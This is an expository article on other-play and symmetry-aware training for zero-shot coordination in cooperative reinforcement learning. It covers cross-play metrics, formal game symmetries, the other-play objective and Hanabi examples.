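# Other-play and symmetry-aware training against arbitrary conventions in cooperative reinforcement learning

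## Self-play, arbitrary conventions and unfamiliar partners

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. They usually train with copies of themselves, which can leave them unable to work with other partners. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give the example of two robots on a collision course. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left, so each training run settles on one side by chance. Robots from the same run never collide, but robots from separate runs have an even chance of having learned opposite sides, in which case they crash.

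The side a run settles on is an arbitrary convention, meaning a way of acting that works only because both partners share it, even though another would have worked just as well. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method to prevent such conventions. Other-play trains each agent with a randomly relabelled version of its partner (with left and right swapped, for instance), so the agent gains nothing by relying on one interchangeable label over another.

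### Self-play and cross-play scores

Researchers model tasks of this kind as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), in which agents share one reward but each sees only part of the state. A Dec-POMDP specifies the agents, the possible states, the actions and observations open to each agent, the reward and the number of steps. It also specifies the probabilities of starting states, transitions between states and observations. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and picks an action, the agents receive the shared reward, and the state changes.

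Each agent $i$ chooses actions using only its action-observation history $h_i$, which is everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. Its policy $\pi_i(a \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a$ next. One training run produces a policy for every agent, and together these form the joint policy, which is $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ with two players. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that this pair collects on average. Self-play training searches for the joint policy with the highest $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. In the swerving game, two joint policies achieve the highest expected return, so the objective does not favour either.

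To find out whether separate runs are compatible, researchers swap the partners, which they call cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two joint policies $\pi^A$ and $\pi^B$ as the average over the two possible seatings:

$$XP(\pi^A, \pi^B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi^A_1, \pi^B_2) + J(\pi^B_1, \pi^A_2)\right]$$

The scores of all pairings among several runs form a square table called the cross-play matrix. The diagonal cells contain each run's score with itself, and their mean is the self-play score. The mean of all the other cells is the cross-play score. The SP–XP gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score, and a large gap shows that the runs learned incompatible conventions.

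Suppose the robots score 1 for passing and 0 for crashing. Every cell on the diagonal is 1, every other cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expected gap is 0.5, although no pair ever scores 0.5. Wolski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Yokai, a cooperative game. Cross-play scores clustered around several values, so an average over a few runs could easily leave out one of the clusters.

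### Why two-player zero-sum games escape the problem

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and these programs do not fall apart when they meet an opponent from outside the training run. The reason lies in the structure of two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $u$ be the first player's payoff, which the first player wants high and the second wants low. Let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be two equilibria, that is, pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Then

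$$u(x,y) \le u(x,y') \le u(x',y') \le u(x',y) \le u(x,y).$$

The first step holds because $y$ is the second player's best reply to $x$, so changing to $y'$ cannot lower the payoff. The second holds because $x'$ is the first player's best reply to $y'$, and the remaining two steps repeat the argument with the equilibria swapped. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, all the payoffs in it are equal. A player can therefore use its strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent using a strategy from another, and lose nothing. Treutlein and colleagues add that this covers optimal opponents. Against a weak opponent, two equilibrium strategies may win by different margins, though neither falls below the guaranteed value.

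With a shared reward, the second player also wants a high $u$, so the first and third inequalities reverse and the chain no longer holds. Both robots swerving left is an equilibrium worth 1, and so is both swerving right, but if one swerves left and the other right, the reward is 0.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give two examples of how a wrong assumption about the other player affects an agent's payoff. In the competitive example, the agent plans for the worst case and takes the branch that guarantees at least 3 points, then gets 7 because the human opponent errs. In the cooperative example, it takes the branch that yields 8 if the human makes the matching choice. The human chooses differently, and the agent gets 1, the lowest possible payoff.

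Agents with shared rewards can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium, a problem that is easy to confuse with arbitrary conventions. For example, agents may not signal because no one would listen, and not listen because no one signals. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that such equilibria are hard for agents to leave by changing one at a time. These equilibria have low self-play scores, whereas arbitrary conventions can cause failures with unfamiliar partners even when self-play is close to perfect.

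### What each side may assume about a stranger

Hu and colleagues asked what learning rule designers should agree on so that their separately trained agents will be compatible. For example, several firms build self-driving cars, which will meet in traffic situations that nobody can list beforehand. The firms can agree on a general learning rule in advance, but each carries it out alone, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) specifies that they cannot agree on the random seeds that start their training runs. In this setting, called zero-shot coordination, each designer trains a joint policy, keeps one agent from it and discards the others. The remaining agents then play together without having met and without further training.

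Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem that assumes less about the partner. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot joining an existing football team, whose players may come from anywhere and need not have been prepared for a newcomer. However, the newcomer usually gets some chance to learn about its teammates. For the card game Hanabi, Bard and colleagues recommended showing the agent ten games that its future teammates had played among themselves. Treutlein and colleagues describe the aim as finding a best response to the mix of teammates the agent is likely to meet.

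The two assumptions can lead to different behaviour in the same game. Suppose that slowing down earns the robots 0.8 if both do it and nothing if only one does. An ad hoc agent that expects ordinary self-play partners should swerve, for an average of 0.5, because none of those partners ever slows down. If both designers have prepared their robots for strangers, both robots can slow down and earn 0.8. Self-play would never find this solution, because robots trained together can earn 0.2 more by coordinating how they swerve.

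Authors do not always distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that later work extended "zero-shot coordination" to include partners trained by other methods and people, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork. The narrower sense, in which partners are normally trained by the same method, is still in use, and cross-play measures coordination in that sense.

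Even in that sense, cross-play is a stand-in for what the definition requires. Ideally, several teams would each write their own version of a method, but that takes a lot of work, so most experiments run one program from several random seeds. Hu and colleagues defended this shortcut as a quick screening test, because agents that cannot cooperate with agents from another seed of the same program are unlikely to cooperate with other partners, let alone people. Wolski and colleagues tested the shortcut by building 22 variants of other-play that differed in network design and training details, then discarding the 11 that played poorly even in self-play. Agents from the same variant but different seeds scored 4.89 on average in cross-play, and agents from different variants scored 4.85, a difference well within the statistical error. This supports the shortcut only for other-play, with one underlying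 training algorithm and one game. All the variants also came from a single research group, so they are probably more alike than versions written by rival firms would be.

### Conventions and focal points

The philosopher David Lewis gave what is still the standard account of conventions in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One* (2026) summarises a convention, on this account, as a regularity of behaviour that solves a group's coordination problem when there are several solutions and the group has to settle on one. Driving on the right in the United States is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) observes that eating and sleeping are not conventions, though everybody does them. A convention persists because each person expects the others to follow it and so follows it too. Each would gladly have done the opposite if the others had.

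Lewis applied the same idea to meaning. In his signalling game, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Both players gain if the act fits the state. Either signal can stand for either state, as long as both players use the same code.

*Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, although most philosophers have taken them to need a group. It describes a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night to remind herself that she has taken her pill. A tipped bottle could just as easily have meant that she hadn't taken it, and a visitor would not know how to read it. A self-play agent is in much the same position, since only a copy of itself needs to interpret its signals.

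Strangers can sometimes coordinate without an established convention. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York should go to meet. Any street corner would work if both chose it, but each friend can expect the other to think of a famous place. Such a place is a focal point, an option that stands out because of its meaning outside the game. A focal point can work at a first meeting if the same option stands out to both partners, while a convention needs a history of people following it. In Hu and colleagues' version of zero-shot coordination, the partners have no shared history and no shared meanings for their labels, so they can rely only on the rules and the payoffs.

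Agents built on large language models read the labels, so they can use focal points to coordinate, but only if both agents find the same labels salient. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested often did not. In one game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on to tell the other which it is. For half of the maximum reward, the first player can instead remove a wall and let the partner see the animal. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that neither reading of the light had any inherent advantage but decided that "on" usually means the cat, while its partner, GPT-5.2, treated "on" as naturally meaning the dog. In another game, one option stood out by its description and a different one by the structure of the game, and programs that language models had written independently did not choose consistently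 between the two.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence on other-play comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own.

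On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand, at the cost of one of the group's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which extends a stack if it is the next one needed and otherwise costs the group one of its three lives.

The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the group loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. Every card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a group that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers let it keep its points, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The choice matters much more for strangers than for familiar partners, who seldom misread each other.

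Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, from eight initial tokens, 17 recovered by discarding and four earned by completing stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards they need to play, so good players also infer something from a partner's choice of hint. For example, a partner might point out your only red card when the red stack is still empty. You are told only its colour, but your partner had little reason to mention the card unless you could play it.

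People rely heavily on such inferences. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) took 9,017 plays from online games between human pairs and calculated how likely each card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The actual failure rate was 26.2 percentage points lower. A partner who simply tends to point at playable cards would also produce a difference, so this does not prove that the players shared a code. The games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players may well rely on such inferences less.

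A beginner can work out what the red hint meant by asking why anyone would give it. Self-play agents often invent meanings that can't be worked out this way. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to announce that the partner's newest card was playable, though nothing in the rules ties those colours to the newest card. Hu and colleagues paired two agents from separate runs and found that one used a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second". Agents trained this way averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with each other's.

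Separate runs sometimes learn similar conventions. Bard and colleagues found that one of their algorithms, Rainbow, learned nearly the same strategy every time, usually hinting a rank to show that the newest card was playable. They suspected that its very short memory and heavy early exploration limited it to a few strategies. Such agents would show a small SP–XP gap, but an outside partner would still have to guess what their hints meant. A large gap is therefore good evidence of arbitrary conventions, but a small gap does not rule them out, because every run may have learned the same ones.

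In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game, two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. Neither cook has private information, and the difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

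## What counts as a symmetry of a game

For the swerving robots, left and right are interchangeable because swapping the two names for both robots at once changes neither how the game works nor its rewards. Slowing down is not interchangeable with swerving, since its reward is 0.8 instead of 1. Interchangeable options are harder to spot by eye in larger games, but they must be identified exactly because other-play relabels partners using only the symmetries it is given.

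### The formal definition

A symmetry $\phi$ of a Dec-POMDP renames the states, each agent's actions and each agent's observations. Every renaming is a bijection, so each item takes the name of one item in the same set and no two items end up with the same name. Let $a$ be a joint action (one action per agent) and $o$ a joint observation. Then $\phi$ is a symmetry if, for all states, joint actions and joint observations,

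$$\begin{aligned}
b_0(\phi(s)) &= b_0(s)\\
P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) &= P(s' \mid s, a)\\
O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) &= O(o \mid s, a)\\
R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) &= R(s, a)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $b_0$ is the probability that the game starts in a given state, $P$ the probability of moving from one state to the next, $O$ the probability of what the agents observe, and $R$ the shared reward. This is the definition of Treutlein and colleagues, restricted to symmetries that do not swap players. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) adds that in games where the available actions change, a symmetry must turn legal actions into legal actions. In Hanabi, for instance, players cannot give hints once the information tokens have run out.

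Forkel and colleagues write out one symmetry in full for a version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees a cat or a dog with equal probability. She can set a light to "on" or "off", give up 3 points to reveal the animal to Bob, or bail out for 1 point. Unless she bails out, Bob then either guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 1 point. The symmetry swaps "cat" and "dog" in the states, in what Alice sees, in what Bob sees after a reveal, and in Bob's guesses. It does not change the light. Swapping "on" and "off" without changing the animals also meets all the conditions, though Forkel and colleagues do not write that symmetry out.

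The symmetries of a game form a group. Changing nothing is a symmetry, reversing a symmetry gives a symmetry, and so does performing two in a row. The cat-and-dog game has four symmetries: change nothing, swap the animals, swap the signals, or swap both.

### Relabelled policies and equivariance

A symmetry acts on an action-observation history by renaming each entry. It acts on a policy by the rule

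$$\phi(\pi_i)(a_i \mid h_i) = \pi_i(\phi^{-1}(a_i) \mid \phi^{-1}(h_i)).$$

To follow the relabelled policy, an agent translates its history back into the old names, finds the action the original policy would take, and translates that action into the new names. Suppose Alice's code is "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog. Swapping the animals changes it to "on" for a dog and "off" for a cat. Swapping the signals has the same effect, and doing both restores the original code.

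Relabelling both agents' policies by the same symmetry never changes their expected return:

$$J(\phi(\pi_1), \phi(\pi_2)) = J(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Relabelling both policies by a symmetry of the game turns every possible episode into a renamed episode with the same probability and rewards. Relabelling only one policy may not preserve these. If Alice uses one code and Bob interprets the light using the other, they lose 10 points every time, although each would earn 10 with their own training partner.

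A joint policy is equivariant if $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every symmetry $\phi$ in the group. It is symmetry-breaking if even one symmetry changes it. Alice and Bob's two codes are therefore both symmetry-breaking, even though swapping the animals and the signals together leaves each code unchanged.

An equivariant policy can still treat two interchangeable options differently once the agent's history distinguishes them. If Bob has seen only the light, swapping the animals leaves his history unchanged, so an equivariant policy must give the guesses "cat" and "dog" equal probability. Guessing then earns 0 on average, so he does better to bail out. If Alice has shown him a cat, the swap changes his history into one with a dog. Equivariance then requires only that he guess "dog" after seeing a dog as often as he guesses "cat" after seeing a cat, so he can guess correctly every time. In the best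 equivariant joint policy, Alice reveals the animal and Bob names it, which earns 7 points.

### A game with three actions

Forkel and colleagues also give an example small enough to check completely. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
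| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents themselves are not swapped, the only symmetry other than the identity is to swap actions 1 and 2 for both agents. Swapping them for only one agent would turn a payoff of 2 into −2. Action 3 cannot be swapped with either, because it is the only action that pays 1 whatever the partner does.

Two joint policies achieve the best self-play return, which is 2. In one, both agents always choose action 1, and in the other, both always choose action 2. The symmetry turns each policy into the other, so the game gives no reason to prefer either. When agents from different policies are paired, they get −2. In a large population divided evenly between the two policies, half of the pairings return 2 and half return −2, so the average is 0.

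An equivariant policy must give actions 1 and 2 equal probability. If the first agent chooses each of them with probability $p$ and the second agent with probability $q$, both avoid action 3 with probability $4pq$, and they then win 2 or lose 2 equally often. Otherwise they get 1, so the expected return is $1 - 4pq$. An agent that always chooses action 3 gets 1 with any partner, which is half of what self-play partners get together, but it never gets −2.

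### Grid worlds and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues illustrate symmetries with a robot that has to reach a goal in the middle of a room. Mirroring the room left to right, top to bottom or both ways leaves the task unchanged, as long as the moves are swapped to match, so that "up" becomes "down" when the room is mirrored top to bottom. If the goal is moved off a mirror line, reflection across that line is no longer a symmetry.

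The starting position matters as well. If the robot always starts in the bottom left corner, a policy of going up and right can reach the goal, while its mirror image sends the robot into a wall. The reflection therefore fails the condition on starting states. Hu and colleagues' original definition lacked this condition and would have counted the reflection as a symmetry, although their proof that relabelling both agents leaves the return unchanged depends on the condition. The later definitions include it.

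In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable because they differ only in name. A colour permutation renames the colours of the cards, stacks and hints, but does not change the play and discard actions. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such permutations, including the one that changes nothing.

Ranks in Hanabi are not interchangeable, because only a 1 can start a stack. Reversing the order of the ranks is not a symmetry either, because the deck has more 1s than 5s. Even the 2s, 3s and 4s, which are equally common, differ in when players can play them.

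Hu and colleagues add that colours are interchangeable only if players have no side information about them. If both players had read a guide that gives red hints a special meaning, they could safely treat red differently. Permuting the colours also leaves some conventions unchanged. One agent that Hu and colleagues trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

### Symmetries that swap the players

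Under the definitions of Hu and colleagues and of Forkel and colleagues, a symmetry leaves each player fixed. Treutlein and colleagues also allow a symmetry to rename the players, in which case each player takes over the policy of the one it replaces. If two players are interchangeable in this sense, an equivariant joint policy must give them the same policy up to a renaming of actions and observations.

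Requiring interchangeable players to follow the same policy can lower their reward. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they both drive to the same place. If they could plan together, they would split up and earn 2. If they must follow the same policy and cannot communicate, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, since a partner that tosses a coin is equally likely to be in either place. If each taxi has a permit for only one destination, and the two permits differ, the taxis are no longer interchangeable and each can go where its permit allows.

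In the game with three actions, swapping the players removes some incompatible solutions. The return $1 - 4pq$ reaches its maximum of 1 when either $p$ or $q$ is 0. One training run could produce a first player that always chooses action 3 and a second player that picks randomly between actions 1 and 2, and another run could produce the reverse. Both joint policies are equivariant as long as the players stay in place, and both return 1 in self-play. In cross-play, one seating pairs the two agents that choose action 3 and returns 1, while the other pairs the two random agents and returns 0 on average. If interchangeable players must use the same policy, then $p = q$, and the only optimal policy is for both to always pick action 3.

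### How many relabellings to allow

A definition of symmetry can also admit too many relabellings. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game of two rounds and ten levers. In each round both players pull a lever, and they get 1 if they choose the same one and −1 otherwise. After the first round each sees what the other pulled. All the levers are interchangeable at the start, so equivariant players choose at random and match one time in ten, for an average of −0.8. What they can do in the second round depends on the relabellings allowed:

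| Relabellings allowed | Best equivariant play in round two | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| One renaming of the levers for the whole game, players fixed | Both pull the lever that player 1 pulled before | 0.2 |
| The same, and the players may swap | Repeat the lever after a match; otherwise choose at random between the two levers already pulled | −0.7 |
| A separate renaming for each round | Choose at random among all ten | −1.6 |

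The highest figure overstates how well agents from separate training runs play together. "Follow player 1" and "follow player 2" are both equivariant when the players stay fixed, and separate runs may settle on either. When agents with different rules are paired and their levers don't match, they either both repeat their own lever or both switch to the other's, so they miss again. Their average total is −1.6, no better than pulling levers at random. If swapping the players also counts as a symmetry, neither rule is equivariant.

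The last row follows from how the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined symmetry in 1988. They treat a player's choices after different histories as belonging to separate agents, whose actions can be renamed separately. Players then cannot express "the same lever as before", even though repeating a successful choice seems an obvious thing for two strangers to do. Treutlein and colleagues therefore use one renaming for the whole episode. They acknowledge that this can allow too much coordination in other games and leave open whether a definition between the two would work better.

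### Finding the symmetries

For a small game, a computer could try every renaming and check the conditions, but the number of renamings grows very fast with the size of the game. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, which follows from earlier work by Kang and Kim. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes, and no known method is guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time. Hanabi has far too many states to write out, so researchers instead read the colour permutations off the rules. The resulting list is correct but possibly incomplete.

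### Four assumptions about the environment

Other-play assumes that the environment has exact symmetries, that designers know them before training, and that both designers have the same set because they know the same game.

Many environments have only the trivial symmetry, which changes nothing. Relabelling the partner then has no effect, so other-play is the same as self-play. This is harmless if the game has a single best joint policy that every run finds. Otherwise, separate runs can still settle on incompatible policies.

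A symmetry must preserve rewards exactly, so a small change to them can remove it. Suppose that, in the game with three actions, the agents earn 2.01 instead of 2 when both choose action 1. Swapping actions 1 and 2 now changes a reward, so it is no longer a symmetry. With the players fixed, only the trivial symmetry remains, and other-play reduces to self-play. The best joint policy is for both agents to choose action 1, and two designers with perfect optimisers would coordinate on it. But both choosing action 2 is still an equilibrium, worth 2, and a training run that drifts towards it can get stuck there.

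If each agent independently ends up with action 1 with probability $p$ and with action 2 otherwise, the expected return in cross-play is

$$2.01p^2 + 2(1-p)^2 - 4p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is very close to 0. It exceeds the safe return of 1 from action 3 only if $p$ is above about 0.85 (or below about 0.15, when nearly everyone picks action 2). An extra payoff of 0.01 therefore stops other-play from favouring action 3 but does little to help strangers agree on another action.

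Designers could ignore differences up to some tolerance, but they would have to agree on the tolerance. Such near-symmetries also need not form a group, because applying two in a row can exceed the tolerance. Suppose three options give rewards of 2, 2.01 and 2.02, and the tolerance is 0.01. Swapping the first two is allowed, and so is swapping the last two, but doing one swap after the other can replace the option worth 2.02 with the one worth 2, a difference of 0.02. The method in *Expected Return Symmetries* learns relabellings that only need to hold approximately.

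Forkel and colleagues say the big drawback of other-play is that the symmetries must be known in advance. If the designer omits a symmetry, some arbitrary conventions remain. Including a false one can be just as damaging. For example, if a designer wrongly listed slowing down as interchangeable with swerving, the robots would treat all three actions alike and lose the one safe choice.

Two designers can also disagree about whether a symmetry exists. Suppose one models the road as flat, treats left and right as interchangeable, and trains a robot to slow down. The other includes a slight slope that makes swerving right worth 1.01, and trains a robot to swerve right. Each choice is sensible for the designer's own model, but the robots earn nothing when they meet because only one of them slows down.

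### When designers have different models of the game

Hu and colleagues assume that the game is common knowledge, meaning that both designers know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that this is unrealistic outside board games and simulations. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the assumption means that every designer has an identical copy of the simulator. Designers would have to share code or agree on the simulator's details, but they are supposed to be strangers who share only a general approach. Rescue robots from different manufacturers, for example, would probably have been trained on different models of a disaster zone.

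Small errors in these models can make coordination much worse. In the game with payoffs of 2.01 and 2, suppose each designer estimates both payoffs, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05, and picks the action with the higher estimate. Each would choose action 1 about 56 per cent of the time, and their agents' average payoff when paired would be about 0.03.

Anwar and colleagues replace the single known game with a distribution of possible games. The true game is drawn at random, and each agent sees its own noisy version of it. The designers know the distribution and how the noise works, but not which game was drawn or what the other agent saw. Treating the true game as part of the hidden state, and each agent's noisy version as part of its private observations, turns this back into an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Existing methods, including other-play, then apply to this larger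 game.

The larger game can have symmetries that the individual games lack. In one test, two agents choose among three levers whose payoffs vary around an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. They earn the lever's payoff if they choose the same one and lose 2 if they don't. In any single draw the payoffs almost certainly differ, so no two levers are interchangeable. But all the payoffs come from the same distribution, so swapping two levers together with their payoffs leaves the larger game unchanged. Other-play can use that symmetry to stop agents from favouring a lever because of its number, while still letting them respond to the payoffs they see.

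Anwar and colleagues trained agents on this game and on a 16-round version in which each agent sees the other's previous choice. Self-play agents generally coordinated poorly with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play on the noisy game did well with partners whose observations were as noisy as in training. But when one agent's observations were more accurate than the other's, the pair did only as well as if both had the less accurate observations. Varying the noise levels during training largely solved this in the 16-round game, where an agent with perfect information and a partner with very noisy information then did about as well as two agents with perfect information. Varying the noise made almost no difference in the single-round game, because the agents could not learn from each other's choices.

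Both partners needed this broader training, since pairing an agent that had it with one trained at a fixed noise level brought little improvement. The designers are also still assumed to share knowledge of the distribution of games and the noise. Anwar and colleagues relaxed this assumption in the 16-round game by giving agents only a rough idea of how noisy their partner's view was, and the agents still coordinated well. The evidence for other-play in this setting comes only from the lever games, because the researchers used a different method in their two larger environments, training an agent against a varied population of partners.

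## The other-play objective and how agents are trained on it

Other-play uses a designer's list of a game's symmetries to change the training objective. Hu and colleagues introduce the idea with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers at the same time and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 whichever lever they match on. Strangers can do no better than choose a lever at random, which earns an average reward of 0.1.

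In the main version, nine levers each give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Any renaming of the nine levers leaves the game unchanged, so the game has 9! = 362,880 symmetries, all of which keep the 0.9 lever fixed.

If you pull one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, a stranger who reasons the same way can't tell which one you chose. They match you with probability 1/9, so your expected reward is 1/9 × 1, or about 0.11. If you both decide to pull the lever that gives 0.9, you get 0.9 every time, because there is only one such lever.

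Self-play never finds this solution, just as it never finds the robots' option of slowing down. Hu and colleagues trained agents from 30 random seeds with each method. The self-play agents earned a reward of 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

### The two objectives

Let $\Phi$ be the group of symmetries and $|\Phi|$ the number of symmetries in it. The two methods maximise different quantities:

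$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Self-play:}\quad & J(\pi_1, \pi_2)\\
\text{Other-play:}\quad & J_{OP}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))
\end{aligned}$$

Other-play thus scores a joint policy by pairing the first agent with every relabelled version of the second and averaging the returns. In the lever game, this gives:

| Joint policy | Self-play return | Other-play return |
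|---|---|---|
| Both pull lever 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| One pulls lever 1, the other lever 2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Both choose at random among the nine | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Both pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under other-play, two agents that both choose lever 1 score no better than two that choose different levers, because relabelling moves the second agent's choice to each of the nine levers equally often.

The same calculation explains why other-play favours revealing the animal in the cat-and-dog game. A shared code for the light earns 10 in self-play, but two of the four symmetries reverse Bob's reading of it, so its other-play return is 0. Revealing the animal earns 7 under either objective.

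The other-play objective is an average, so it does not protect against the worst case, although Hu and colleagues describe the aim as a policy that is "maximally robust" to partners who break symmetries differently. In the game with three actions, other-play chooses the safe action 3. If matching on action 1 or 2 paid 10 instead of 2, choosing action 1 would average (10 − 2)/2 = 4, so other-play would choose it despite losing 2 points half the time.

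### Why relabelling one partner is enough

The formula above relabels only the second agent. Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling both agents independently gives the same result. Imagine that each player draws a symmetry at random before the game and follows the policy relabelled by that symmetry until the end. This is the uniform mixture of the policy's relabelled versions, written $\pi_i^\Phi$. The claim is that

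$$J_{OP}(\pi) = J(\pi_1^\Phi, \pi_2^\Phi).$$

The proof starts from the fact that relabelling both agents by the same symmetry never changes their return. For any symmetry $\psi$,

$$J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)) = J(\psi(\pi_1), \psi\phi(\pi_2)),$$

where $\psi\phi$ means applying $\phi$ and then $\psi$. Since this holds for every $\psi$, it also holds on average over all of them:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|^2}\sum_{\psi}\sum_{\phi} J(\psi(\pi_1), \psi\phi(\pi_2)).$$

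Now hold $\psi$ fixed and let $\phi$ run through the whole group. The combination $\psi\phi$ then equals each symmetry exactly once, because it equals a given symmetry $\chi$ only when $\phi = \psi^{-1}\chi$. We can therefore write $\chi$ in place of $\psi\phi$ and sum over $\chi$:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|^2}\sum_{\psi}\sum_{\chi} J(\psi(\pi_1), \chi(\pi_2)).$$

Each pair $(\psi, \chi)$ has weight $1/|\Phi|^2$, which is the probability that two players drawing independently get that pair. The sum is therefore the expected return when each player follows its own mixture.

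For example, suppose both agents originally pull lever 1. Whether we relabel the levers for only the second agent or for both, the chance that they pull the same lever is one in nine, or about 0.11.

The proof needs the symmetries to form a group, so a designer who uses only some of them must choose a set that is closed under combination and reversal. Suppose there are three equal levers and the designer lists only "change nothing" and "move every choice one lever along". If one agent pulls lever 1 and the other pulls lever 2, relabelling only the second agent's choice gives lever 2 or 3, so the agents never match. Relabelling both choices independently makes them match one time in four, when both end up on lever 2. Adding "move every choice one lever back" completes the group, and the agents then match one time in three under either method.

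Each player also keeps the same relabelling for the whole episode, so a partner can learn from that player's earlier choices, as in the two-round lever game.

This result means that the other-play return is the average cross-play score that separate runs would achieve if they all found the same joint policy up to relabelling, with every relabelling equally likely. It does not measure how well agents would do together if their policies differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues also concluded that other-play is the best rule for designers who share no labels, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that this assumes the objective has a single maximiser.

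A policy that maximises the other-play return can still break symmetries itself, because only its mixture is certain to be equivariant. Suppose that in the original three-action game, the first agent always chooses action 3 and the second always chooses action 1. Swapping actions 1 and 2 changes the second agent's policy, but the pair earns 1 either way, the highest possible other-play return.

### The training loop

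To train on this objective, a designer adds a translation step between each agent and the game:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a symmetry $\phi_i$ for each agent, independently and with equal probability for every symmetry.
2. When the game produces an observation $o_i$, the program gives agent $i$ the translated version $\phi_i^{-1}(o_i)$.
3. The agent picks an action $a_i$, and the program passes $\phi_i(a_i)$ to the game.
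4. The game follows its usual rules, moves to the next state and pays the usual shared reward.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with the same symmetries until the episode ends. The learning algorithm updates the policies using the translated observations, the actions the agents picked and the rewards.

Suppose that in a game of Hanabi, Alice's symmetry swaps red and blue and Bob's changes nothing. Bob holds a red 1, but Alice's policy receives it as a blue 1 and the red stack as the blue stack. If the policy outputs a blue hint, the program gives Bob a red hint, which correctly identifies his red card. Colour hints therefore keep their literal meaning.

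If Alice uses a red hint as a private code for "discard your first card", this translation makes Bob see a blue hint instead. Across all the relabellings, he sees red only one time in five, so the code rarely works and training is unlikely to reinforce it.

Treating the relabellings as part of the game's hidden state makes the training problem an ordinary Dec-POMDP whose expected return is $J_{OP}$. Any algorithm that can learn the original game by self-play can therefore be used. Hu and colleagues used an algorithm that learns the value of each action, Treutlein and colleagues used a basic policy gradient method, and Wolski and colleagues used independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent improves its own policy by policy gradients.

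Other-play still needs a capable learner. All 11 variants that Wolski and colleagues kept used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. These networks did much better in Yokai than networks without memory. A larger bonus for random action choices also helped every type of network they tried.

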